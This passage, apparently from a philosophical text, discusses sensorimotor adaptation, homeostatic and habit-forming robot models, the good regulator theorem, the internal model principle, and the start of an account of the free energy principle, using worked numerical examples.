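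Researchers still dispute whether vision itself turns upright. In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar (2014) reports on wearing glasses that swap left and right, and traces the dispute to the metaphor of a "visual image" that must either stay inverted or turn back. The recovery of movement is less controversial. According to Sachse and colleagues, it comes before any change in perception and depends on the wearer actively exploring the surroundings.

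Adapting to inversion takes much longer than adapting to prisms that merely shift the view sideways. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *Visual adaptation to an inverted visual field* (2022), explain why. Suppose a person's hand lands a distance $e$ to the right of a target, and the person corrects the next reach by half of the error they see. If the goggles only shift the view, the person sees the error correctly, so

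$$e_{\text{next}} = e - 0.5e = 0.5e$$

and a miss of 4 cm shrinks to 2 cm and then to 1. If the goggles swap left and right, a miss to the right looks like a miss to the left. The correction then has the wrong sign:

$$e_{\text{next}} = e + 0.5e = 1.5e$$

A miss of 2 cm grows to 3 cm and then to 4.5 cm. More practice with the same rule increases the error, so the learner has to change the rule.

One way to adapt is to keep an internal estimate of how movements affect errors, and to relearn it when it fails. Performance should then get worse before improving smoothly. Lillicrap and colleagues found that people's pointing did get worse before improving, but the improvement was uneven, and performance was still unstable after eight days. They concluded that people improve by some unknown mechanism. So human adaptation is not good evidence that an organism can manage without an internal model,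 nor is it clear evidence that people use one.

Adaptation to inverted vision is better evidence about norms. On Di Paolo's original account, a bacterium's norms come from what its metabolism needs to keep going. A goggle wearer with helpers nearby would stay alive without learning to draw or ski, and would be safest taking the goggles off. Still, a wearer who reaches for a cup and misses has plainly made a mistake.

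A defender of metabolic norms could reply that clumsiness is dangerous in ordinary life, so natural selection gave people brains that correct it. This is probably true and explains why people have the ability, but the explanation depends on the survival of ancestors, which plays no part in Di Paolo's account of norms.

### A robot with its sensors swapped

The psychologist J. G. Taylor had used Ashby's theory to explain adaptation to distorting spectacles. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo turned this explanation into a simulation of a robot that has to approach a series of lights. The robot's controller is a small network of simulated neurons, and each neuron's activity serves as an essential variable. If the activity goes too high or too low, the neuron's connections begin to change.

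Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed this design closely and give the rules for the change. One of them is

$$\Delta w = \delta\,\eta\,p\,z_1 z_2$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the connection from one neuron to another, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the outputs of the two neurons, $\eta$ is a rate of change, and $\delta$ keeps the strength within a fixed range. The factor $p$ depends on the receiving neuron. It is zero while that neuron's activity lies between −2 and 2, so the connection strength stays the same. If the activity goes outside that range and $p$ becomes 0.5, then with $\delta = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and outputs of 0.5 and 0.8, the strength grows by 0.02 at that step.

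Ashby's homeostat jumped to a random setting when a magnet moved too far, whereas the robot's rule makes small changes that depend on what the two neurons are doing. The rule doesn't refer to lights, and no part of the robot measures whether the robot is getting closer to one.

A genetic algorithm selected robots for how well they approached lights with normal vision and how well their neurons stayed within a permitted range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which no earlier generation had experienced. The robots could no longer approach lights, and in most cases their neurons also left that range and their connections began to change. After long periods of failure, they adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

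Santos and colleagues made the task more like repeatedly putting goggles on and taking them off. Their agent has three neurons and lives for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its sensors swap every 250 seconds. After the first swap, it keeps turning in circles and barely approaches the light. Its performance with swapped sensors then improves steadily over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, until it can reach the light either way. In 10,000 runs of the best agent, performance with normal vision stays high throughout, so unlike the homeostat, the agent keeps its old skill while it acquires the new one. Once adapted, it also switches between the two conditions without its neurons leaving their bounds.

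But the bounds may not be necessary for this kind of recovery. In *Adapting to Your Body*, Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo (2007) evolved agents that adapt to large changes in their sensors without a separate mechanism for slow adaptation. Their explanation of how these agents move from one way of behaving to another is only partial, and it had to refer to variables in the environment as well as the network.

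### Stable neurons and reaching the light

The 2000 robot changes until its neurons are stable. It recovers because it was built so that stable neurons go with reaching the light, but it could have been built without that link.

Suppose a robot has one neuron, whose connections change whenever its activity exceeds 2. In robot A, the activity is the angle in degrees between the robot's heading and the light, divided by 30. In robot B, it is 180 minus that angle, all divided by 30.

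| Direction of the light | Activity in robot A | Activity in robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead (0 degrees) | 0 | 6 |
| To one side (90 degrees) | 3 | 3 |
| Directly behind (180 degrees) | 6 | 0 |

Both robots have the same limit and the same rule for changing. Robot A keeps changing until it faces the light, and robot B until it faces away. A third robot whose activity was always 1 would never change, so if its sensors were swapped it would stay lost without any sign of internal trouble.

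In the 2000 experiment, evolution made the link, but the scoring didn't guarantee it. A robot scored well if it reached lights and was stable with normal vision, which left open what would happen when it failed to reach them. Its neurons might leave their bounds, or they might settle into another stable pattern while the robot drove in circles. This is presumably why the swap upset the neurons only "in most cases".

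Santos and colleagues closed this gap by selection. With swapped sensors, their agents scored points for being unstable and missing the light in the first half of life, and for being stable and reaching it in the second half. Other researchers designed networks with a stronger link between internal stability and behaviour, and these coped much better with bodily disruptions the agents had never experienced. Researchers have since applied the technique to more complicated bodies, as in *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015). These methods make the link more dependable, but the designers had to do a lot of work to get it.

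Santos and colleagues also make it easier to argue that the robot represents something. They selected agents whose neurons became unstable when the agents failed, so on a theory like Dretske's, instability has the function of indicating failure. It could also indicate failure wrongly, for example if a fault drove a neuron out of bounds while the agent was beside the light. The argument is weaker for the 2000 robot, because its designer never rewarded it for being unstable when it failed. In both cases, instability doesn't indicate what went wrong or where the light is.

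A separate problem is that, as with the homeostat's relay, a designer chose the bounds, and leaving them does not harm a simulated neuron. *Need is All You Need* (2022) describes the homeostatic features of such earlier models as imposed "from the outside-in". In lecture slides from 2006, Di Paolo raised a similar difficulty, asking students how an essential variable can leave its bounds without causing death and, if it can, in what sense it is essential. He blamed the puzzle on equating adaptation with viability.

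One response is to make the robot's behaviour depend more on its own history. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, gave a simulated agent two separate stable regions for its neural activity and used evolution to link each region to approaching a different kind of light. While the neural activity stays in one region, the agent tends to keep approaching the corresponding light, which helps keep the activity there. The preference is therefore durable, but it can change if the activity leaves the region and the connections reorganise. The preference consists of this mutual support between behaviour and neural activity, and no component stores it as an instruction. However, evolution supplied both links, so although the agent can acquire a preference between the two options, it is not the source of either option.

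### Habits that keep themselves going

Enactivists have a more ambitious answer, that a habit can set its own norms. Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019), in *Towards modelling social habits*, quote Barandiaran's definition of a habit as "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination". The behaviour maintains the mechanisms that produce it. For example, playing the piano strengthens the brain connections that make playing easy, and a pianist who stops practising gradually loses them.

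On this view, a habit, like a metabolism, lasts only as long as its own activity renews it. Events are good or bad for the habit depending on whether they let it continue or disrupt it. When a goggle wearer reaches for a cup and misses, the miss disrupts a long-established coordination between eye and hand, so it counts as a failure even though it has no effect on survival.

It could also remove the arbitrary link between neural stability and reaching the light, which are separate in the 2000 robot. In a habit, the behaviour is itself part of what has to remain stable, so nobody has to connect it to stability.

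Egbert and Barandiaran published a computer model of this idea in 2014. The state of their simulated robot is a point in a space whose axes are its sensor readings and motor speeds. The controller works as follows:

1. As the robot moves, the controller records some of the states it passes through, and the direction in which each state was changing.
2. When the robot later comes near a recorded state, the record pushes the motors to repeat the recorded change.
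3. The record also pulls the robot's state back toward the recorded path.
4. Records that the robot revisits gain influence, and the others fade.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*, give the correct formula for the pull:

$$\Gamma(a, v) = a - \left(a \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right)\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the difference between the recorded state and the present one, and $v$ is the recorded direction of change. The formula removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. Suppose a recorded state has a sensor reading 0.3 higher than the present one and a motor speed 0.4 higher, and the recorded change was only in the sensor reading. Then $a = (0.3, 0.4)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $\Gamma = (0, 0.4)$. The pull raises the motor speed to bring the robot back to its path, without changing its progress along the path.

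A habit is precarious because its records fade. Suppose a record loses 1 unit of weight every second and gains 10 for each second the robot spends near it. If the robot repeats a movement every 20 seconds and spends 3 of them near the record, the record gains 30 and loses 20 each time, so it lasts. If an obstacle cuts those 3 seconds to 1, the record gains only 10 per repetition and gradually disappears.

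In the simulations, the robot formed repeating, self-sustaining patterns of movement. In one case, an outside program drove it back and forth near a light, and the robot kept moving this way after the program stopped. Since the controller can set only the motors, each pattern also depends on how the robot's movements change what it senses. The same controller therefore forms different habits in different surroundings.

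The recorded states make this model easier to reconcile with representation than its authors might like, because they are stored traces of earlier experience that guide behaviour after that experience is over, much as methylation does in *E. coli*. The modellers intended them as an abstraction from what happens in a nervous system, so the records need not correspond to separate parts of a brain. None of them marks a movement as good or bad, so the controller would preserve a movement toward the light or away from it equally well.

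That neutrality makes it harder to explain why the goggle wearers recovered the particular skills that the goggles had disrupted. If any self-sustaining pattern would do, a wearer could have settled into sitting still with eyes closed. An enactivist could say that habits support one another. Dressing, writing and eating all depend on reliable reaching, so together they favour its return. This is plausible, but a robot that keeps up one repeated movement doesn't demonstrate it. People also want to pick up the cup, and that want may well involve a representation of a goal.

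### Smoking, ruts and too many norms

Addiction shows how far a habit's norm can differ from what is good for the organism. Each cigarette helps maintain the craving and routines that lead to the next one. By the habit's own standard, a cigarette is therefore good and a week in hospital without one is bad, although the reverse is true for the smoker's survival.

Enactivists can accept this conflict, which is a realistic feature of their view. Smokers certainly experience a missed cigarette as a failure, and a theory with only metabolic norms has no standard by which it is one. But a theory that also gives habits norms has to say which norm belongs to the person. If survival always takes priority, habits get their norms only from metabolism, and the goggle wearers are hard to explain again. If every habit has equal authority, the smoker who wants to quit and the habit that prevents it are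 just two patterns competing to continue.

The most promising answer is to judge a habit by how well it fits with a person's other habits. Smoking can make running harder, use up money needed for other activities and upset a family, so a smoker could have reason to quit without thinking about death. This answer is less convincing for somebody whose whole life is organised around a drug. The addiction may support most of that person's other habits, so by this measure quitting would be bad. Most people would still say that the person is badly off, and survival or suffering explains that better than how well the habits fit together.

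Another danger is finding norms everywhere. Carts on a dirt road follow the ruts that earlier carts left, and deepen them. If traffic stops, rain and grass slowly remove the ruts. The pattern is therefore self-sustaining and precarious. The sides of a rut even push a straying wheel back, much as the records in the 2014 model pull the robot back to its path. Yet it would be strange to say that a cart does something wrong when it leaves the rut.

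Requiring adaptivity as well would exclude the ruts, because a road does nothing to counter a decline in its traffic. Addiction passes this test rather well, since a smoker with two cigarettes left at midnight may walk to a petrol station for more. The robot in the 2014 model probably doesn't pass, because its controller pulls it back according to where it is and does nothing special when its records begin to fade.

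A further restriction would be that the pattern must belong to an individual that maintains itself in other ways. This gives a second reason to exclude the ruts, and it also excludes the robot, whose wheels and circuits would be fine if it never formed a habit. The goggle wearers and the smoker still qualify. But habits could then set norms only in a living body, which restores part of the role that the appeal to habits was meant to take from metabolism. An enactivist could accept that requirement and still hold that survival doesn't determine what those norms are.

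## The theorem that every good regulator has a model

In 1970 Conant and Ashby announced a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such a theorem could establish that a bacterium or a robot contains a model without the usual examination of its parts. Ashby had built the homeostat two decades earlier, and nothing in it described its surroundings. Conant and Ashby's paper had more than 1,700 citations by November 2024, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. If the theorem is true and covers living things, a cell that regulates itself well has to be a model of something, and it is hard to see how enactivists could be right about it.

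### What Conant and Ashby proved

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are whatever varies from shot to shot, such as the bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture. They affect both the system (the bird and the gun) and the regulator (the hunter's brain), which together determine the outcome.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

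$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of occasions on which outcome $z$ occurs. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally common. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator would make $H(Z)$ smaller.

Suppose the weather is cold on half of all days and warm on the other half, and a regulator can respond in three ways:

| Weather | Gas fire | Electric fire | Open window |
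|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | comfortable | uncomfortable |
| Warm | uncomfortable | uncomfortable | comfortable |

The main step in the proof shows that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator always opens the window on warm days, but on cold days lights the gas fire three times out of four and opens the window otherwise. The room is then comfortable on 87.5 per cent of days, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. If the regulator lights the fire more often on cold days, the probabilities of the outcomes become more unequal and the entropy falls. A mixture of this kind can always be shifted in one direction or the other to make the probabilities more unequal, so it can't be optimal.

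An optimal regulator can still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. On cold days it could toss a coin to choose between the gas fire and the electric one, and the room would be comfortable either way. The coin toss doesn't improve the outcome, so a simpler regulator would always use the gas fire. Without such mixing, each state of the system has exactly one response. This gives a mapping $h$ from the states of the system to the states of the regulator, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model.

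A regulator that opened the window on every cold day and lit a fire on every warm day would keep the room uncomfortable all the time, but the entropy would again be zero, so by Conant and Ashby's measure this regulator is also optimal. They begin with a set of good outcomes and acknowledge that the different measures of success aren't always equivalent, but their proof uses only entropy. So even if the theorem showed that a regulator must model something, it wouldn't show that the regulator must model what is good.

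Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain "must" model its environment, and that this was no longer in question.

### Why a mapping is not much of a model

The regulator with the coin is as good as any other, but it is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because the weather doesn't determine its response. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". So their proof is about the simplest optimal regulators, although their title refers to every good one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with pointing this out. Evolution might produce fairly simple regulators, since useless parts consume energy, but it doesn't guarantee the simplest or the best.

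A bigger problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. In the weather example, the whole model is the rule "if cold, gas fire; if warm, open window". It doesn't describe how the weather changes or what a fire does to a room. If a fourth response had made the room comfortable in all weathers, the simplest optimal regulator could have given that response every day. Giving the same response in every state is also a mapping, so a regulator that ignored the weather would count as a model of it.

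Conant and Ashby recognize that the word "model" is hard to define. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map that gets only the connections right, and they find no natural point at which something stops being a model. They remark that, it seems, one could make a claim like their title true just by adjusting the definitions, but they still think their own definition is worth singling out.

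In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth adds that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the true state of the system, so a regulator that copied its input to its output would qualify as a model. Real regulators have only sensor readings, so Wentworth limits the regulator to those. He also replaces the goal of low entropy with that of high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that works out how probable each state of the system is and acts on the result. It need not actually work this out, since a printed table that lists a heater setting for each thermometer reading could produce the same behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on this version and also allows for noise in the outcome.

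Wentworth then asks when a regulator would really have to store a model, and gives four conditions:

1. It has to make the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives at different times, so it has to keep some of the earlier information until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
4. Later information can present it with many different problems, and any two different estimates of the system's state call for different decisions in at least one of them.

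For example, a courier hears the chance of a storm in the morning and learns the day's destination at noon. If the only possible destination has a ferry worth taking when the chance of a storm is below 30 per cent, the courier only needs to remember whether it was below that cut-off. If there are many possible destinations with different cut-offs, the courier has to remember the chance itself. Wentworth proves that under the four conditions, the information the regulator keeps has to match its best estimate of the system's state.

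This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, but simple organisms don't obviously meet the conditions. *E. coli* keeps a trace of recent concentrations and uses it only to decide how soon to tumble, so it resembles the courier with a single destination. Classical results in control theory leave a similar gap. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that they show an optimal controller can work from an estimate of hidden conditions, not that it has to. The paper tries to prove the stronger claim for agents facing a range of tasks.

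### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result called the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham published it in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states it informally as the principle that a good controller incorporates a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track. The same applies to disturbances it has to cancel.

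A heater in a draughty room shows how this works. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, $u$ the heating and $L$ the heat loss, both in degrees per hour, so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - L$$

Suppose the heating is proportional to the shortfall, $u = -kx$. The temperature settles where heating equals loss, at $x = -L/k$. With a loss of 2 and $k = 1$, the room stays 2 degrees too cold. Raising $k$ to 4 reduces the shortfall to half a degree, but no value of $k$ removes it, because without a shortfall there would be no heating.

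The controller can remove the error if it also has a quantity $z$ that builds up while the room is too cold:

$$u = z - kx, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -x$$

Now the system is steady only if $x = 0$ and $z = L$. The stored quantity $z$ settles at 2, which equals the heat loss, although nothing in the controller measures heat loss. If a window opens and the loss rises to 3, $z$ rises to 3. Engineers call this an integrator, and the methylation level in *E. coli* works in much the same way.

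The controller's model is the behaviour of $z$ when there is no error. If the heat loss is constant, $z$ is constant too. If the loss rose and fell in a daily cycle, an integrator would no longer cancel it exactly, and the controller would need a part that could oscillate on its own with a 24-hour period. Wonham quotes the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by "the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes. Maturana's pilot only kept his dials within limits, and could have landed without a shape in his head.

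Wonham also proves a version that doesn't require linearity. It needs four assumptions:

- Whatever state everything starts in, the controller and the thing it controls end up following the outside process that drives them.
- Regulation is perfect, which means that the error eventually reaches zero and stays there.
- The controller receives no outside signal while the error is zero, so its next state depends only on its present state.
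- Different states of the outside process eventually make a difference to the controller.

If all these assumptions hold, the controller goes through states that match those of the outside process one for one. Wonham adds that the third assumption follows if regulation has to stay perfect across a sufficiently rich range of variations in the system's parts.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object that a controller with some margin around its target must, in a noisy world, keep responding even inside that margin, which violates the third assumption behind this family of results. They also find it hard to motivate a further assumption in the standard version, that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They note that the "model" in these results is a relation between two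 systems that a designer or theorist describes from outside, and not necessarily a mechanism in the controller.

An Alignment Forum explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, raises the worry that the result may be trivial. If one describes both the controller and the environment so coarsely that each has a single state, each is automatically a copy of the other. The fourth assumption determines how coarse the description is, and for some systems it makes the result trivial in this way.

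Still, the integrator is a case where good regulation requires something a bit like a representation. The quantity $z$ tracks the heat loss and keeps the heating on when there is no error to respond to. It can also be wrong, for instance just after the window opens. But this requirement comes from the engineer's demand for zero error, which is seldom necessary for survival. Blood glucose only has to stay within a range, and the principle does not apply to an organism that regulates itself in this way, however well it does so.

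### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues, who also examined the internal model principle, proved a theorem that covers regulation within a range. It doesn't require the regulator to be optimal, simple or free of error, but it changes what it means to have a model.

In this model, the agent and its environment are two coupled, deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The agent's state $x$ determines its action $r(x)$. The action moves the environment from state $y$ to a new state $y'$ and produces a sensor reading $s$. The agent then moves to a new state $u(x, s)$.

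A simple thermostat fits this description. It has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree in each step with the heater on and cools by one degree in each step with it off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It turns the heater on at 19 or less, turns it off at 21 or more, and leaves it as it was at 20.

Somebody also has to specify a good set, which contains the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. Here it contains every combination with a temperature from 18 to 22. The thermostat doesn't succeed from every starting point, since nothing it does can undo a start at 30 degrees. Virgo and colleagues therefore call an agent a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a collection of combinations such that:

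1. it contains at least one combination;
2. a system that starts in it never leaves it; and
3. all of it lies inside the good set.

The thermostat has one with four members:

| Now | New temperature | Effect of the reading | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | 20 | none | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | 21 | turns the heater off | off, 21 |
| off, 21 | 20 | none | off, 20 |
| off, 20 | 19 | turns the heater on | on, 19 |

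The room repeats this loop indefinitely, so the thermostat is a good regulator. But it doesn't satisfy the internal model principle, because "on" leads to "on" at 19 degrees and to "off" at 20, although both temperatures are good. Ruffini (2025) likewise argues in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that on/off thermostats in general lack the internal model that exact regulation requires, because they swing around the target and never settle on it.

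An observer can now assign a belief to each state of the thermostat by listing the temperatures that go with it in the regulating set $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

This function is the belief map. It maps "on" to the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" to the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

Such labels would be arbitrary if they could change in any way at all. Virgo and colleagues require them to change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set $B$, takes action $a$ and gets reading $s$. The states that are still possible are

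$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\,y' : \text{some } y \in B \text{ leads to } y' \text{ and } s \text{ under } a\,\}$$

The person may forget some of this and end up with a vaguer belief, but must not rule out anything that is still possible. A belief map is consistent if the belief it assigns to the agent's next state always includes everything in the update.

When the thermostat is on, its state means "19 or 20". It heats the room, so the temperature must now be 20 or 21. If the reading is 21, the thermostat switches off, and "off" means "20 or 21", which includes 21. If the reading is 20, the thermostat stays on, and its state again means "19 or 20". A careful person would be certain of 20, but this loss of information is allowed as forgetting. The two updates from "off" work in the same way, so the map is consistent.

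The theorem also requires a goal for the agent. A second function, the normative map $\phi$, specifies this goal by listing, for each state of the agent, the environment states that are good in combination with it. For the thermostat, these are 18 to 22 in both states. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its belief map is consistent, at least one of its beliefs is non-empty, and each belief $\psi(x)$ lies inside $\phi(x)$. Such an agent always "believes" that things are going well.

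They prove that, with the two maps defined this way, an agent is a good regulator exactly when it is a subjective good regulator. The proof is short because both definitions describe the same facts. If a system never leaves the regulating set, the next temperature is always one that goes with the thermostat's next state, which is what it means for the belief to update consistently. The other conditions translate just as directly.

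Every good regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. The theorem applies equally to a device that regulates a room's temperature and to an organism that regulates its own. In both cases the model is of the environment.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has one state and does nothing but stay in place. If it keeps the door open, it is a good regulator, so by the theorem it has a belief too. Its single state stands for every situation in the regulating set, and the belief amounts to "the door is open". This belief satisfies the definition because the door is still open after each gust of wind, but the belief never changes, whatever happens.

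They call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change with each clue and witness. They think many simulated agents with no obvious model fall between the two. Such an agent solves its task partly by changing its own state and partly by relying on how its body and surroundings behave.

The thermostat is also in between, though much nearer the doorstop. We can measure how much information its state carries about the room's temperature. As the room goes round the loop, it spends half its time at 20 degrees and a quarter each at 19 and 21, so its temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the heater is on leaves two equally likely temperatures, which reduces the entropy to 1 bit. The thermostat's state therefore carries half a bit about the temperature, while the doorstop's state carries no information about the door. Virgo and colleagues don't offer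 a measure, and say that much remains to be worked out about what makes a model nontrivial.

Ruffini proposes a different theorem that does quantify it. He counts a regulator as good if the record of what happens has a shorter complete description with the regulator than without it. A regulator has a model if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. Suppose the room's temperature record takes 1,000 bits to describe without a regulator and 900 with one. The difference is 100 bits, and Ruffini shows that explanations in which the regulator and the world share much less information than that are improbable. Each missing bit roughly halves the support for such an explanation, so 10 missing bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. By this standard, an on/off thermostat has a very compressed model that includes, for example, the fact that heating warms the room.

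This result is about probabilities, and it assumes from the start that simpler explanations are more likely. Like Conant and Ashby's entropy, it doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since a record of terrible outcomes can be simple. A heater stuck at full power that kept a room at a steady 50 degrees would score well if the temperature varied a lot without it.

### What the observer supplies

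The beliefs we attribute to a thermostat depend on choices that the facts about the thermostat don't determine. Virgo and colleagues list three: which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it.

The regulating set with four members is only one way of describing how the thermostat succeeds. The largest regulating set has eight members. For instance, it also includes a room at 18 degrees with the heater on, which is safe because the room warms up and joins the loop. If an observer uses the largest set for the same thermostat and the same good set, "on" means "18 to 21" and "off" means "19 to 22", and these beliefs also update consistently.

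A different observer might take the good set to be 10 to 30 degrees instead of 18 to 22. The loop still lies inside this wider set, so neither the original beliefs nor the thermostat needs to change. The thermostat's thresholds are 19 and 21, and the numbers 18 and 22 don't appear anywhere in it.

The definition of regulation also treats agent and environment alike, apart from a technical difference in the order they act. One could just as well treat the room as the agent. At 19 degrees it would "believe" that the heater is on, at 21 that the heater is off, and at 20 it would be undecided. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry and explain that calling one side the agent is a stance the observer takes.

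Even with these choices, whether a given set of beliefs fits depends on how the thermostat and the room behave. If "on" meant "exactly 19 degrees" and "off" meant "exactly 21", the beliefs would fail at the first step, because the room goes from 19 to 20 with the heater still on. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in describing as real the patterns that make an interpretation possible.

But a belief that fits is a representation in the strict sense only if it could be false. While the thermostat stays in its regulating set, the beliefs from the theorem are always true, because the observer obtained them by listing the temperatures that actually occur. They can be false only if the observer keeps the same interpretation in a changed environment. Suppose somebody opens the windows in winter, and the room stays at 12 degrees with the heater running. An observer who still reads "on" as "19 or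 20" will say the thermostat is mistaken. Another observer could read "on" as "12", which also updates consistently in the new conditions, and find no mistake.

Deciding between them requires something else. For a thermostat, that might be the designer's intention. For an organism, Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. This leads back to theories like Dretske's, in which selection gives a state its function. The theorem doesn't replace those theories or provide evidence for them.

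It therefore doesn't refute the enactivist, who denies that a cell needs an internal stand-in for its surroundings or its good. The doorstop has no such stand-in, and the theorem applies to it anyway. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Their models arise from the dynamics and do not explain them, and they think that in biology such models may be closer to the enactive idea of meaning than to the traditional idea of a computational model. (They also see a resemblance between their belief map and the matching of inner and outer states in the free energy principle, but don't know whether there is an exact connection.)

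The theorem also doesn't help an enactivist show that a system has no model. A robot that steered by a detailed stored map would satisfy it too, and the observer's interpretation might correspond closely to what is in the robot's memory. Because the theorem applies to both the robot and the doorstop, biologists can't use it to determine which of them a bacterium resembles. They still need to know about the bacterium's receptors and methyl groups.

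Some critics of computational theories of mind have conceded more than Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem requires. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which draws on autopoiesis, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and that a thermostat has one of room temperature. It argues that the theorem leaves open what kind of physical organisation the model must belong to for genuine agency or experience. That is a fair reply to someone who infers consciousness from good regulation. But the theorem supports the concession only if "model" means no more than a mapping.

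Even on the most generous reading, these theorems are about models of the world. In the 2025 theorem, the observer specifies the good set before the proof begins, and the normative map restates it. The proof gives no reason to expect the agent to contain a record of what is good.

### Existence as the good set

Enactivists will dislike the idea that an observer supplies the norm, since they hold that an organism's norms are its own. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could perhaps accommodate this view by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. For an organism, that set is its viability region.

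The earlier cell that burns one unit of energy for each unit of distance it moves toward food shows what this would involve, if it stays at the food once it arrives and keeps its energy topped up. Let the agent's state be its energy $E$, and the environment's state be the distance $d$ to the food. The cell never dies if $d$ is at most $E$, so the largest regulating set contains exactly those combinations, and the belief map is

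$$\psi(E) = \{\,d : d \le E\,\}$$

A cell with 5 units of energy therefore "believes" that food is at most 5 units away. After one step it has 4 units and "believes" that food is at most 4 away, as it should. The edge of the regulating set separates the cells that will survive from those that will starve. This limit of survival determines a belief about the surroundings, without anyone having to invent a goal for the cell.

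The example also shows how little such a belief requires of the cell. With food 8 units away, a cell with 5 units of energy lies outside the regulating set, so the theorem no longer applies to it. If an observer keeps using the same belief map, the map assigns the cell the false belief that it will arrive in time. But nothing in the cell, including its energy store, has the function of indicating distance.

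One of the proposal's three difficulties is that a regulating set has to keep the system in the good set forever, and every real organism dies eventually. Taken literally, the proposal implies that no organism is a good regulator of its own existence. An observer could get round this by including a clock in the environment and requiring the organism to survive only until a certain date, but the observer would have to choose the date too. Adding randomness doesn't obviously help either, because the theorem covers only systems without it, and Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem.

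It is also unclear what "still exists" means. Virgo and colleagues leave aside how to describe autopoietic organisation mathematically. Beer and colleagues did something similar for the glider, but even there the limits depended partly on the observer. Under the proposal, the system's own organisation would largely determine the good set, but the observer would still decide what counts as the same system and which regulating set to use.

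The most serious difficulty is that things other than organisms also persist. An undisturbed rock stays in the set of states in which it exists, so it is a good regulator of itself, with a model as trivial as the doorstop's. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be precarious or to respond differently as it approaches its limits. Enactivists would have to add both conditions, as they already do when they distinguish living things from rocks.

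## The free energy principle

In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an observer has to specify which states are good for an organism. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts instead from the states the organism is usually in. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) calls these the organism's phenotypic states. A living human's core temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37 degrees Celsius. On Friston's view, an organism that persists behaves as if it expected to be in its phenotypic states and acted to avoid surprises. Its prior expectations therefore specify what is good for it.

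In the free energy principle, the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is its probability. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has about 4.6. The long-run average of surprise is a form of entropy, so an organism that keeps this average low stays within a limited range of conditions.

### The formula and a body at 35 degrees

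Surprise is often hard to calculate, because it depends on every possible cause of an observation. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never smaller than surprise, so a system that reduces its free energy also puts a lower ceiling on its surprise. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(s,o)] = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)] - \ln p(o)$$

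For body temperature, the terms mean the following:

- $o$ is the reading from the body's temperature sensors, and $s$ is the actual core temperature, which the sensors register with some error.
- $p(s,o)$ is the generative model, which gives the probability of each combination of temperature and reading. It includes the prior $p(s)$, the probability of each temperature before any reading.
- $q(s)$ is the current belief about the temperature, and $\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}$ is an average taken over that belief.
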